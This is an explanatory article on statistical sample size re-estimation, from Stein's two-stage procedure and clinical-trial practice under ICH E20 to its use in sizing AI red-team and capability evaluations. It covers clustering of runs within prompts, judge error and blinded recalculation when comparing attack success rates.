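# Re-estimating sample size midway through AI red-team and capability evaluations

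## How sample size re-estimation works, and what it assumes

Sample size re-estimation is a method for deciding how much data a study needs when its planners do not yet know how much their measurements will vary. They collect part of the data, estimate the variation at an interim look (a planned analysis before the study ends), and recalculate the required sample size by a rule they chose in advance. Statisticians developed the method for clinical trials, where each additional patient adds expense and time. AI evaluators face a similar difficulty, because they have to decide how many test cases to run before seeing any results. This applies both to red-team evaluations, in which testers try to make a system do what it should not, and to capability evaluations, which measure how well it performs a set of tasks.

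The right sample size depends on how often attacks succeed and how much results vary between test cases. Evaluators learn both only by running the evaluation. They can guess from an earlier model's results, but a new model, safeguard or kind of attack may behave quite differently.

### The basic terms

A prompt is one distinct test case, which can be an adversarial input, a task or a scenario for an AI agent. A run is one execution of one prompt. Language models usually generate text partly at random, so the same prompt can succeed on one run and fail on the next. The simplest design uses many prompts and runs each once.

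The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which an attack makes the system do what it should not, under a stated scoring rule. Suppose an evaluator runs 100 prompts once each and counts 20 successes, a rate of 20%. Another 100 prompts from the same source would give a slightly different rate, perhaps 17% or 24%. The standard error measures the typical size of this chance variation. For the average of n independent observations, it equals the standard deviation divided by √n. The standard deviation for a success rate p is √(p(1 − p)), so the standard error here is √(0.2 × 0.8 / 100), or 4 percentage points. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors gives an approximate 95% confidence interval, from about 12% to 28%. Halving the interval's width requires four times as many runs, because the standard error shrinks in proportion to √n.

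Many evaluations compare two systems, for example a model with and without a new safeguard. Such a comparison can declare a difference that does not exist, which is a Type I error, or it can miss a real one. Planners conventionally hold the probability of a Type I error to 5%. Power is the probability of detecting a difference of a given size if it exists, and planners usually aim for 80% or 90%. Low power is a particular worry in safety testing because people can easily misread "no significant difference" as "the safeguard still works".

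### What a wrong guess costs

A fixed-size study settles its sample size before the first run. Take a continuous score, such as a grade from 0 to 100 for how far a response advances a harmful task, with each prompt run once. To estimate the average score to within a half-width d at 95% confidence, the evaluator needs

n = (1.96 × σ / d)²

where σ is the standard deviation of the scores. To compare the average scores of two systems, the number of runs for each system is

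n = 2 × σ² × (1.96 + 0.84)² / δ²

where δ is the smallest difference worth detecting. The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided Type I error of 5% and the 0.84 to a power of 80%. The evaluator chooses d, δ and the error rates. The value of σ is a fact about the system and the prompts, and the evaluator has to guess it. Since σ enters squared, a guess that is too low by a third leaves the study with less than half the runs it needs.

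The table shows this calculation for a true standard deviation of 12, a target half-width of 3 points and a smallest difference of interest of 5 points.

| Guessed standard deviation | Runs planned for one average | Half-width obtained | Runs planned per system in a comparison | Power obtained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 28 | 4.4 | 41 | 47% |
| 12 | 62 | 3.0 | 91 | 80% |
| 18 | 139 | 2.0 | 204 | 99% |

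An evaluator who guesses too high, at 18, spends more than twice the necessary budget and gets a more precise answer than the question required. One who guesses too low, at 8, has slightly less than a 50% chance of detecting a real difference of 5 points, even though the written plan will still list a power of 80%.

The evaluator can instead plan for the worst case. A score between 0 and 100 cannot have a standard deviation above 50. At that maximum, a half-width of 3 points takes 1,068 runs, 17 times the 62 needed when the standard deviation is 12. If a program scores the runs and each costs a few cents, the evaluator may reasonably pay for all 1,068 and skip the interim look. Doing so is much harder to justify if an expert has to read every transcript or if each run is an agent working for several hours.

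The worst case is milder for a single success rate. The variance p(1 − p) is largest at p = 0.5, where a half-width of 5 points requires 385 prompts. At a true rate of 20%, the evaluator would need only 246. Re-estimation therefore saves a modest number of prompts for a single rate in the middle range, but it could save far more for scores whose spread nobody can bound tightly.

### Stein's two-stage procedure

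In 1940 George Dantzig proved that if the standard deviation is unknown, no useful test of an average with a fixed sample size can have power that is independent of the standard deviation. Charles Stein's 1945 paper, *A Two-Sample Test for a Linear Hypothesis*, showed a way around this limit. The two samples are two stages of one study, and the size of the second depends on the spread in the first. The same method can produce a confidence interval of a width chosen beforehand.

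For the continuous score above, with a wanted half-width of 3 points, the procedure goes as follows.

1. The evaluator runs a pilot of 20 prompts and finds a standard deviation of 12.
2. The evaluator looks up the multiplier for a 95% interval in the t distribution with 19 degrees of freedom, one fewer than the size of the pilot. It is 2.093. It replaces 1.96 because 12 is only an estimate.
3. The required total is n = (2.093 × 12 / 3)² = 70.1, which rounds up to 71.
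4. The evaluator runs 51 more prompts, averages all 71 scores, and reports that average plus or minus 2.093 × 12 / √71, or 2.98 points.

If the formula gives a total of 20 or less, the pilot is already large enough and the evaluation ends. With these numbers, that happens when the pilot's standard deviation is 6.4 or lower.

The interval in the last step uses the pilot's standard deviation of 12, although the evaluator by then has 71 scores and could compute a better estimate. Stein's guarantee depends on using the pilot's value. When scores follow a normal distribution, a sample's average and standard deviation are statistically independent, so a pilot with an unusually small spread is no more likely to have a high average than a low one. Choosing n from the pilot's spread therefore does not bias the final average. Whatever n turns out to be, the average of all n scores varies around the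 true value with standard error σ/√n. Dividing the error of that average by s/√n, where s is the pilot's standard deviation, gives a quantity that follows the t distribution with 19 degrees of freedom exactly. The unknown σ cancels out, so the interval covers the true average at least 95% of the time however large σ is. Its half-width never exceeds 3.

This guarantee requires some extra runs. Only 62 runs would have been needed if the evaluator had known from the start that the standard deviation was 12. Smaller pilots require more extra runs because they estimate the spread less accurately. If a pilot of five had given the same standard deviation, the multiplier would be 2.776 and the total 124. A pilot of 60 would bring the total down to 65, but an evaluator who runs 60 prompts before looking can save few runs if the spread turns out to be small.

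The final budget is also uncertain. Even if the true standard deviation is exactly 12, 95% of pilots of 20 runs will give estimates between about 8.2 and 15.8, which lead to totals of 33 to 122 runs. Anyone who pays graders by the hour will want to know that range before agreeing to the design. The evaluator can cap the total, but this could make the result less precise. With a cap of 100 runs and a pilot standard deviation of 15.8, the evaluator would report a half-width of 3.3 points instead of the intended 3. The interval would still have 95% coverage, because the number of runs would still depend only on the pilot's spread.

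### From the internal pilot to ICH E20

Stein's procedure uses the later observations to estimate the average but not the standard deviation, and many practitioners found it odd to leave most of the data out of the second estimate. Janet Wittes and Erica Brittain proposed a more practical version for clinical trials in 1990, in *The Role of Internal Pilot Studies in Increasing the Efficiency of Clinical Trials*. The pilot in their design is called "internal" because it consists of the trial's first patients, who remain in the trial. The statisticians estimate the standard deviation from these patients, put it into the ordinary sample size formula, extend the trial if necessary, and analyse all the patients together at the end with the usual test.

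With this design, an evaluator comparing two AI systems might guess a standard deviation of 8 and plan 41 runs per system. After 20 runs on each, the evaluator finds a standard deviation of 12 and raises the target to 91 per system. The final test uses all 182 scores and a standard deviation recalculated from them. If the interim standard deviation had been 6, the formula would have allowed a total of 23 runs per system, but Wittes and Brittain only let the sample size increase, so the evaluator would still complete 41.

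This simpler approach is slightly less rigorous. If the pilot happens to underestimate the spread, the study stays small and the low figure keeps much of its weight in the final estimate. If the pilot overestimates the spread, the study grows and the additional data correct the estimate. On average, the final standard deviation is therefore slightly too small, and the usual test gives a significant result slightly too often. The excess is minor when the pilot is of reasonable size.

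*E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025) is the US Food and Drug Administration's edition of a draft guideline from the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), through which drug regulators and the pharmaceutical industry agree on technical standards. It defines an adaptive design as one that allows "prospectively planned modifications to one or more aspects of the trial" based on an interim analysis of the trial's own accumulating data. "Prospectively planned" means that the trial's written protocol specifies the possible changes before the trial starts. The definition excludes amendments made in response to unexpected interim results and changes based entirely on outside information. By this standard, a red team that doubles its number of prompts because the early results looked strange has not run an adaptive design.

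ICH separates two kinds of uncertainty in setting the sample size. The first concerns nuisance parameters, which affect how large the trial must be but are not what it is meant to measure. The draft's examples are the standard deviation of a continuous outcome and the control group's response rate for a yes-or-no outcome. The second concerns the effect size, which is the difference between the treatments. In the version that FDA published, trial statisticians should re-estimate nuisance parameters from blinded data, which do not show who received which treatment. In some cases, such as a reasonably large two-group trial of whether one treatment is better, they may then be able to justify the conventional final analysis. A trial meant to show that a new treatment is no worse than the old one by more than a set margin may need a different method, because the conventional analysis can raise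 the Type I error. This is relevant to AI evaluators, who often want to show that an update has not weakened a safeguard.

Recalculating the sample size from the effect size is riskier. If the analysis ignores the adaptation, the probability of a Type I error (finding a difference where none exists) can more than double, from the customary 5% to over 10%. ICH therefore wants an independent committee to handle the interim results in these trials. For either kind of recalculation, planners should set the minimum and maximum sample size, the rule they expect to use for recalculating, and the method of analysis beforehand.

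ICH also expects sponsors to justify an adaptive design against simpler alternatives, including fixed ones. *EU pharmaceutical groups suggest fixes to ICH E20 guideline* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that drug companies and European industry groups objected to this in their comments, arguing that adaptive designs seem to need more justification than others. The requirement looks sensible for AI evaluations, because a fixed design is sometimes so cheap. The draft also cautions that adaptive designs may be a poor choice when patients enrol quickly and their outcomes arrive slowly, since most of the sample may be in the trial before the interim analysis can change anything. This caution applies less to AI evaluations. Slow human grading could create the same problem, but an evaluator can hold back the remaining prompts until the grades arrive.

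E20's concept paper dates from November 2019. The ICH Assembly endorsed the draft on 25 June 2025 and opened it to consultation, which in the United States ran until 1 December 2025, according to a notice in the Federal Register (2025). At its meeting in Rio de Janeiro in June 2026, the Assembly adopted an annex on good clinical practice, the only final guideline listed in Swissmedic's *Meeting of the International Council for Harmonisation* (2026). RAPS's *Final ICH Q1 stability testing guideline expected to be released soon* reports that the Assembly adopted Q1, which covers how long medicines keep, at its Prague meeting on 17 and 18 November. GMP-Verlag's *ICH* news page lists Q1 as adopted "among other things", so there is a small chance that E20 was adopted too. Without an announcement of its adoption, E20 is best treated as a draft as of early December 2026. According to its explanatory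 note, it should not be taken as full regulatory acceptance of its contents, and existing regional guidance stays in force.

### Four assumptions

Stein's guarantee and the looser clinical practice that followed depend on conditions that clinical statisticians can often take for granted. Four of these conditions are doubtful in AI evaluations: the variance does not depend on the mean, the pilot is large enough to estimate the variance, observations are independent, and the variance is the same before and after the interim look.

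Success rates violate the condition on variance and mean because their variance, p(1 − p), depends on the rate p. When the true rate is below one half, a pilot that happens to contain too few successes underestimates both the rate and the variance. The evaluator then stops early and keeps the low estimate, whereas a pilot with too many successes leads to more runs, which correct the estimate. This hardly matters for rates between 30% and 70%, where p(1 − p) stays between 0.21 and 0.25. Near zero, the variance is almost proportional to the rate, so an evaluator can't know the variance without knowing the rate.

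How large the pilot must be depends on how the scores are distributed. If they are normally distributed, a pilot of 20 with a standard deviation of 12 is compatible with a true standard deviation between roughly 9 and 18, and Stein's multiplier accounts for this imprecision. No such correction is available when most scores are zero and a few are very high. When the outcome is a success rate, a pilot with no successes gives an estimated variance of zero.

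Results are independent if knowing one doesn't help predict the next, beyond what the evaluator already knows about the whole set. The 71 runs in Stein's example are independent if they come from 71 prompts drawn separately from a large pool, but not if they come from seven prompts run about ten times each or from 71 rewordings of the same trick. In the last two cases, scores rise and fall together, so the true standard error is larger than the standard deviation divided by √71.

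Finally, the pilot has to resemble the runs that follow it. For adaptive clinical trials, ICH says the final interpretation should consider differences in results between stages, and any change in the kind of patients who joined after the interim analysis. Red-team campaigns can drift in more ways, since attackers learn as they go and developers may patch the model halfway through. Suppose the pilot of 20 runs shows a standard deviation of 12, matching the true value at that point, and the true value then rises to 18 for the remaining 51 runs. Stein's formula still gives an interval of plus or minus 2.98 points with a nominal coverage of 95%, but the actual coverage would be about 87%.

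## Choosing what to measure and what to count as one observation

An evaluator who runs 200 prompts ten times each collects 2,000 results. The claim that the campaign has to support determines whether these count as 2,000 independent observations. Statisticians call the exact quantity that a study aims to estimate, including the population it refers to, the estimand. Evaluators need to settle the estimand before the interim look, because each estimand has its own variance and therefore its own required sample size.

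### Five claims and the designs they need

The statement "attacks succeed 10% of the time" could describe a whole population of prompts, such as everything a particular attack generator might produce, in which case the 200 tested prompts are only a sample. It could also describe just those 200 prompts, if they form a benchmark that developers use to track their models. The table lists both claims and three others that campaigns often have to support.

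| Claim | One observation | Design |
|---|---|---|
| Average success rate over a population of prompts | A prompt, with the average of its runs | A random sample of many prompts, with few runs each |
| Success rate on a fixed benchmark | A run | Every prompt in the benchmark, with repeated runs |
| Chance of at least one success in k tries | A prompt, with a set of k runs | Many prompts, with at least k runs each |
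| Upper bound on a rare success rate | A new prompt, run once | As many different prompts as the bound requires |
| Difference between two systems | A prompt that both systems receive | The same prompts, number of tries and scoring rule for both |

Repeated runs are a poor substitute for new prompts when the claim is an upper bound over a population of prompts, because a system that resists ten prompts a thousand times each may still fail on an eleventh.

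The claim about k tries matters because real attackers can try again. If one run of a prompt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k independent runs is 1 − (1 − p)^k. The average of this chance across prompts depends on how much p varies between them. Suppose the average success rate is 10% and the attacker gets ten tries. If every prompt succeeds 10% of the time, about 65% of prompts will succeed at least once. If a tenth of the prompts always succeed and the others never do, the figure stays at 10% however often the attacker tries.

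Real attacks lie between these extremes. *Prompt Optimization and Evaluation for LLM Automated Red Teaming* (Freenor, Alvarez and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment that generated 384 attacks and ran each one 50 times, with GPT-4o as the attacker, the target and the judge that scored the responses. Many attacks had success rates near zero, while a smaller group succeeded much more often. One run per attack would have given the same average, apart from chance, but would not have revealed these two groups.

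Freenor and colleagues chose the number of attacks using the worst-case formula with a margin of 5 points. They ran each attack 50 times, mainly to limit computing costs, and found that further runs barely changed the estimates. Fifty runs are enough to show the general shape of the distribution but are less useful for ranking individual attacks, because the 95% interval for an attack that succeeds half the time extends about 14 points either way.

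### Why nobody can re-estimate a single success rate blind

ICH prefers re-estimating nuisance parameters from blinded data, which is easy to do for a score from 0 to 100. A statistician can tell the team that the interim standard deviation is 12 without revealing anything about the average.

When the measure is a success rate, revealing the variance also narrows the rate to two possible values, because the variance is p(1 − p). A team told that the standard deviation is 0.3 can work out that the rate is either 10% or 90%, and will usually know which. Announcing only the new sample size can reveal the same information. If the team wants a half-width of 5 points and runs each prompt once, a revised total of 139 prompts implies a variance of about 0.09, and so a rate of about 10% or 90%.

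In a comparison, the statistician can pool the results of both systems and keep the difference hidden. A campaign that estimates a single rate is always unblinded at the interim look, because the interim result is an estimate of that rate. The evaluator should write down the recalculation rule beforehand and apply it mechanically. Otherwise, a developer can find reasons to extend the campaign if the interim rate is embarrassing or stop it if the rate is flattering.

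A partial solution is to plan for a success rate of 50% and use the interim data only to estimate how strongly results cluster within prompts. A statistician can share this estimate because it does not determine the success rate. However, if successes are uncommon, the campaign would use far more prompts than it needs, almost three times as many at a true rate of 10%.

### Variation between prompts and between runs

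To describe clustering mathematically, let pᵢ be the probability that one run of prompt i succeeds, and let p be the average of pᵢ over the population of prompts. The between-prompt variance B is the variance of pᵢ across prompts. The within-prompt variance W is the average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), which measures how much results vary across repeated runs of the same prompt.

Suppose the evaluator draws n prompts at random and runs each one m times. The average result for a single prompt differs from p partly because that prompt is easier or harder than most, which contributes B to the variance. It also differs because m runs give only an estimate of pᵢ, which contributes W/m. Since the prompts are independent of one another, averaging over n of them divides the total by n:

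variance of the average = (B + W/m) / n

More runs per prompt reduce only the second term. More prompts reduce both.

The intraclass correlation, ρ, is the share of the total variance that lies between prompts, or B/(B + W). It is 0 if all prompts are equally likely to succeed, and 1 if each prompt either always succeeds or always fails. For a yes-or-no outcome, B + W equals p(1 − p), so the formula becomes

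variance of the average = p(1 − p)/(nm) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

The first factor is the variance that nm independent runs would have. The factor in square brackets, the design effect, is how much clustering inflates that variance.

Suppose an evaluator runs each of 200 prompts ten times, with a success rate of 10% and an intraclass correlation of 0.3. The total variance is 0.09, of which 0.027 lies between prompts and 0.063 within them. The design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7, so for this claim the 2,000 runs give about the same precision as 540 independent ones, and the standard error is 1.29 percentage points. If the evaluator treated all 2,000 runs as independent, the calculated standard error would be 0.67 points, and the resulting "95%" interval would contain the true rate only about 69% of the time.

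The evaluator can avoid the error without estimating ρ. Averaging the ten runs of each prompt gives 200 numbers, and their standard deviation divided by √200 already includes both kinds of variation. Changing m for the rest of the campaign, however, requires separate estimates of B and W, so the pilot needs at least two runs per prompt. If p̂ᵢ is the observed success rate of prompt i, the average of p̂ᵢ(1 − p̂ᵢ) × m/(m − 1) estimates W. Subtracting W/m from the variance of the observed rates gives an estimate of B, which can be negative if prompts hardly differ.

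At the interim look, these estimates go into

n = (1.96/d)² × (B + W/m)

where d is the half-width, as before. With seven runs per prompt and a half-width of 2 points, the example needs 346 prompts. If the evaluator ignored clustering, the ordinary formula would call for 865 runs, or about 124 prompts. The real half-width would then be 3.3 points.

Clustering can also occur one level higher, among the prompts. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, point out that benchmark authors usually write only one phrasing of each question, and the same people tend to write them all. They suggest testing several phrasings and treating each question as a cluster. Red teams face a similar problem when 200 prompts are variations on 20 tricks. The trick is then the unit to count, and ten prompts per trick can produce the same design effect of 3.7 even if the evaluator runs each prompt only once.

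The intraclass correlation ρ also affects the chance that a prompt succeeds at least once in several tries. If the probabilities pᵢ follow a beta distribution (a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1) with an average of 10% and a ρ of 0.3, then 36% of prompts succeed at least once in ten tries. Evaluators can use such curves to extrapolate from a few runs to many. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) reports that a mixture of beta distributions fitted to five trials per task closely matched results from 80 trials.

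### Fixed benchmarks and wider populations

If the claim concerns only the 200 tested prompts, the between-prompt variance doesn't contribute to the standard error, because any repetition of the evaluation would use the same prompts and only the runs would vary. The standard error in the example then falls to √(W/(nm)), or 0.56 points. Treating all runs as independent gives 0.67 points, which is slightly too large for the fixed benchmark and far too small for the wider population.

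Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) build their analysis on this distinction in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, report AI 800-3 from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). They define benchmark accuracy as performance on the questions in a fixed benchmark, and generalised accuracy as performance on all potential questions similar to them. They compared methods for estimating both on 22 language models and three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard and Global-MMLU Lite.

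The intervals for generalised accuracy were wider, as the formula predicts. Two models may therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy, according to *New Report*, NIST's February 2026 summary. The usual standard error, calculated across questions, gave valid intervals for generalised accuracy but much too wide ones for benchmark accuracy.

Keller and colleagues also fitted generalised linear mixed models, which estimate how difficult each question is and how capable each AI system is. These narrowed the intervals for generalised accuracy further but required additional assumptions. Such models often assume that difficulties follow a bell curve. Freenor and colleagues found that attack success rates can fall into separate groups, so a red team should check this assumption before relying on the narrower intervals.

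One of NIST's examples shows why evaluators cannot choose the number of runs from the average score alone. A set of models averaged roughly 83% on each of two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one with word problems about tables of data and the other with logical arguments to check. Results on any one question were more consistent in the table task, but its questions differed more from one another, so it has the higher intraclass correlation. An evaluator who wants to generalise beyond the tested questions would gain more from adding new questions on the table task, while repeated runs would help relatively more on the logic task.

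Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured how much the choice of estimand matters. They gave 16 models 99 programming problems and ran each problem five times under each of two prompt templates. Treating all runs as independent produced intervals about half the correct width for performance on new problems, and about twice the correct width for performance on the same 99 problems. With correct intervals for new problems, 12 of the 15 pairs of adjacent models on the leaderboard were statistically indistinguishable.

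An evaluator who cannot run a whole benchmark can run a random sample of its prompts. The evaluator then multiplies the between-prompt term of the variance by the fraction of the benchmark left out, a standard correction that *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) derives for evaluations with repeated calls. If the 200 prompts in the example came from a benchmark of 500, the standard error for the full benchmark score would be about 1.06 points.

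Running every task once does not solve the problem either, because a benchmark on which half the tasks always succeed can produce the same results as one on which every task succeeds half the time. Only the first would give the same score every time. Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026) therefore reserve part of the budget for repeats in *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation*. On a set of 880 coding tasks with five planned runs each, they observed one run of every task and a second run of 220 randomly chosen tasks. When the paired runs rarely disagreed, the evaluators could justify a narrower interval. For 15 of 16 model configurations, this method gave narrower intervals on average than drawing 1,100 runs at random from all 4,400, with a median reduction of 30.6%. The guarantee on these intervals requires choosing the repeats before seeing any results, so it does not hold if an evaluator repeats only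 the tasks with surprising results.

### How many runs per prompt

If new prompts were free, an evaluator who wanted to generalise would run each one once. In practice, a new prompt may take an expert an hour to write and check, while another run costs a few cents. Let the cost ratio be the cost of a new prompt divided by the cost of a run. For a given budget, minimising the variance formula gives the best number of runs per prompt:

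m = √(cost ratio × (1 − ρ)/ρ)

With a cost ratio of 20 and an intraclass correlation of 0.3, the result is 6.8, or about seven runs. The next table compares different choices for a success rate of 10% and a budget of 6,000 times the cost of one run.

| Runs per prompt | Prompts | Total runs | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 285 | 285 | 1.78 |
| 3 | 260 | 780 | 1.36 |
| 7 | 222 | 1,554 | 1.27 |
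| 10 | 200 | 2,000 | 1.29 |
| 20 | 150 | 3,000 | 1.42 |
| 50 | 85 | 4,250 | 1.82 |

Anything between about five and ten runs is nearly optimal, so a rough estimate of ρ is enough, and a small pilot can provide one. Zhou and colleagues estimated the intraclass correlation from two runs on half of their problems and checked it against the other half. The average error was 0.10 to 0.11, and using all five runs lowered it only to 0.08. They recommend a pilot with two or three runs per problem, then spending most of the budget on new problems.

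That advice suits their data, in which the intraclass correlation ranged from 0.59 to 0.95, with a median of 0.74. On average, a model solved about 80% of the problems either in all five runs or in none. Even unlimited repetition could narrow the median model's interval by only 14%, compared with 45% if the intraclass correlation were 0.3. Zhou and colleagues used a low temperature, which makes a model's output less random, and they warn that their figures may not apply at higher temperatures. A red team should therefore measure the intraclass correlation in its own pilot instead of using the 0.74 from coding problems.

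*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) argues for running each prompt many more times. Its method is adapted from reliability engineering, where engineers stress a component to expose its faults sooner. Broadwater gave four models 90 prompts from 18 risk categories. With three runs per prompt at temperature zero, GPT-OSS-20B and Gemma-3N-E4B looked almost equally safe, scoring 0.989 and 0.978 out of 1. With 100 runs per prompt, they failed in 7.8% and 19.5% of runs, respectively.

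The extra runs are unlikely to explain this whole gap. On the same prompts, three runs and 100 runs estimate the same average, only with different precision. Gemma's 100-run results correspond to a score of about 0.88 under the three-run test's rubric. Chance should rarely move the average of 270 runs more than 0.03 away from that, so something else probably differed between the two tests. The comparison between models also depends heavily on what counts as a failure. Gemma failed 2.5 times as often as GPT-OSS-20B when gibberish and unclear refusals counted as failures, 11.4 times as often when gibberish did not count, and 4.2 times as often when only harmful content counted.

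Broadwater's results are more useful for learning how a model responds to an individual prompt. The estimated failure rates settled after about 20 to 50 runs per prompt, and further runs added little precision. Broadwater also cautions that repeated responses may not be fully independent, for example if a temporary server fault affects several of them. In that case, even intervals for a fixed set of prompts would be too narrow.

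### Variation from judges and scaffolds

The largest source of variation is sometimes something other than prompts or runs. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) analysed 141 responses to prompts from the safety benchmark AILuminate, using three AI models as judges. Differences between the judges made up 43.8% of the variance of the average score, while random variation between repeated calls made up less than 0.5%. Messing projects that using three judges and three wordings of the prompt would cut the standard error by 49%, at nine times the cost of a single judge and wording. A much larger design with eight repetitions would cost 120 times as much and cut the standard error by only another 5%.

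Three judges are too few to estimate precisely how much judges in general differ. Whether the interval should account for differences between judges also depends on the claim. If the protocol defines success as whatever one named judge accepts, the choice of judge is part of the estimand. If the claim is about real harmfulness, judges are an additional source of error that adding prompts will not reduce.

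Evaluations of AI agents raise the same question about scaffolds, the software that gives a model its tools and manages its steps. In *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) measured how consistently 22 agent benchmarks rank systems, on a scale from 0 to 1. Reliability was between 0.935 and 0.994 for rankings of fixed combinations of model and scaffold, but between 0.148 and 0.841 for rankings of the underlying models, which should hold for other scaffolds as well. They calculate that even infinitely many similar tasks would raise the reliability of model rankings by no more than about 0.10. A red team testing one product can keep that product's scaffold and spend its budget on tasks, but it would need to test several scaffolds to make a claim about the model itself.

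### When success rates are comparable

A larger sample does not make two success rates comparable if they measure different things. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that many published comparisons of attack success rates have this problem. They consider a comparison meaningful only if the underlying estimands are comparable and the observed rates are valid measurements of them.

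Chouldechova and colleagues' main example is a study that reported a success rate of 89% for a new attack on a Llama 2 model and 31% for an established one. For each harmful request, the new attack generated 392 responses under 49 different settings, and a scoring model picked the most promising one. The established attack generated a single response after 500 steps of optimisation. Chouldechova and colleagues liken comparing these two rates to comparing two-year survival under one medical treatment with three-year survival under another. A request that succeeds in only 1% of tries has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries.

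An "attack success rate" often measures the share of goals that an attacker achieved, not the share of attempts that worked. Repetition alone can raise this rate. When Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 unmodified requests to a smaller Llama 2 model 50 times each at a high temperature, 83% succeeded at least once. The best of 17 specialised attacks in an earlier study had achieved 88% on that model, although the two studies used different judges. Counting goals is reasonable if real attackers can retry easily and both sides of the comparison get the same number of tries.

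Even when the estimands match, the prompts may not represent what the evaluator wants to test. In that earlier study, between 31% and 52% of the supposedly harmful requests succeeded without any attack, depending on the model. Some asked for things like tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed the ten requests about political activities and found that answering would clearly violate OpenAI's policy in one case, be borderline in seven and be acceptable in two. A high success rate on such prompts is weak evidence that a model is unsafe.

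Judge errors can also make two equally safe systems look different. Suppose attacks on both truly succeed half the time. For one system, the judge recognises 90% of the successes but wrongly flags 30% of the failures, so the observed rate is 60%. For the other, it recognises 76% of the successes and wrongly flags 16% of the failures, so the observed rate is 46%. These observed rates match an example by Chouldechova and colleagues in which the judge is 80% accurate on both systems. With 400 prompts per system, each run once, an ordinary test would show a significant difference about 98% of the time. Adding more prompts after an interim look would make this false finding even more likely.

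Chouldechova and colleagues accept red teaming that only looks for examples of dangerous behaviour, since one confirmed example is informative without any rate. For campaigns that compare rates, they recommend defining the estimands precisely, checking that compliance with each prompt would count as a success, and reporting the judge's accuracy separately for each system and attack. They also note that researchers often cannot repair a flawed comparison afterwards unless they kept detailed records. An evaluator who saves the result of every attempt can later recalculate both rates for the same number of attempts.

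To measure the judge's errors, people can score a random sample of each system's responses by hand. The evaluator can then correct the observed rate:

true rate = (observed rate − false positive rate) / (true positive rate − false positive rate)

The true positive rate is the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and the false positive rate is the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. In the example, the correction returns 50% for both systems. Dividing by the denominator, 0.6 in both cases, also makes each interval 1.7 times as wide, and restoring the original width takes about 2.8 times as many prompts. Uncertainty about the judge's error rates widens the interval further, so hand scoring needs its own share of the budget.

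## Recalculating the size of a comparison without seeing the difference

When evaluators compare two systems, they can re-estimate the sample size without learning which one is doing better. They base the calculation on the pooled rate, which is the success rate of both systems combined. A. L. Gould described the method for clinical trials in 1992, and other statisticians later worked out its error rates in detail.

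### Recalculating from the pooled rate

If each prompt goes to only one system and runs once, the number of prompts per system is

n = 2 × p̄(1 − p̄) × (1.96 + 0.842)² / δ²

where p̄ is the pooled rate and δ is the smallest difference worth detecting. This is the earlier formula for comparing two averages, with p̄(1 − p̄) in place of σ². A comparison designed to detect a difference of 5 points could go as follows.

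1. The evaluator chooses a smallest difference of 5 points, a power of 80% and a two-sided Type I error of 5%.
2. Results from an earlier model suggest a pooled rate of 10%, for which the formula gives about 565 prompts per system.
3. The evaluator sets the first stage at about half of that, 280 prompts per system.
4. The protocol sets a minimum total of 565 prompts per system and a maximum of 1,200.
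5. The evaluator draws prompts at random, assigns each to one of the systems at random, and has the responses scored by people or programs that do not know which system wrote them.
6. After the first stage, a script removes the labels and reports 112 successes in 560 runs, a pooled rate of 20%.
7. The formula now gives about 1,005 prompts per system, so the evaluator runs 725 more on each.
8. The evaluator restores the labels and applies the usual test for two proportions to all 2,010 results.

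If the evaluator had stopped at the original 565, the power to detect a 5-point difference would have been about 56%.

If the pooled rate is 20% and the true difference is 5 points, the two rates must be 22.5% and 17.5%, although the statistician does not know which system has which. *A Unified Framework for Robust Blinded Sample Size Re-estimation* (Xu, Li and Friede, 2026) uses these two rates to calculate a separate variance for each system. Using the pooled rate for both systems instead adds only about four prompts per system. Pooling also adds little to the sample size for continuous scores. *blindrecalc* (Baumann, Pilz and Kieser, 2022) reports an increase of eight patients in the whole trial for a power of 80%.

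The minimum of 565 in the example comes from Wittes and Brittain's rule that the sample size may only increase. Later designs also allow decreases, down to the size of the first stage. The maximum matters more for the budget. *Guidance on interim analysis methods in clinical trials* reports that, in its authors' experience, re-estimation increases the sample size more often than it reduces it, sometimes beyond what a trial can afford. For a 5-point difference, the formula never gives more than about 1,570 prompts per system, which it reaches at a pooled rate of 50%. With a cap of 1,200 prompts per system, power falls below 80% once the pooled rate exceeds about 26%, and is 69% when the pooled rate is 50%.

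The protocol also needs a rule for very low pooled rates. At a pooled rate of 2%, the difference cannot be 5 points, because even if one system accounted for every success, its rate would be only 4%. The formula still gives a sample size, but it is no longer meaningful. The evaluator can complete the minimum sample, but should not choose a smaller δ after seeing the pooled rate.

### Keeping the interim look blind

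Evaluators often already know one system's success rate, so they can work out the difference from the pooled rate. If the old model had a success rate of 15% on the same pool of prompts last month, a pooled rate of 20% implies that the new model's rate is about 25%. Clinical researchers may also have a rough idea of how the control group will respond, but AI evaluators may have thousands of earlier runs of the same system. As with a single success rate, the best protection is to apply the recalculation rule mechanically.

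Other outcomes can also reveal the labels. A new safeguard may lead to distinctively worded refusals or much shorter responses. *Maximum type I error rate inflation from sample size reassessment* shows that blinded recalculation can raise the Type I error if the treatments differ on a secondary outcome, because investigators can use that outcome to guess who received which treatment. The paper warns especially against unscheduled recalculations. A script that outputs only the pooled count is therefore safer than a statistician who reads unlabelled transcripts.

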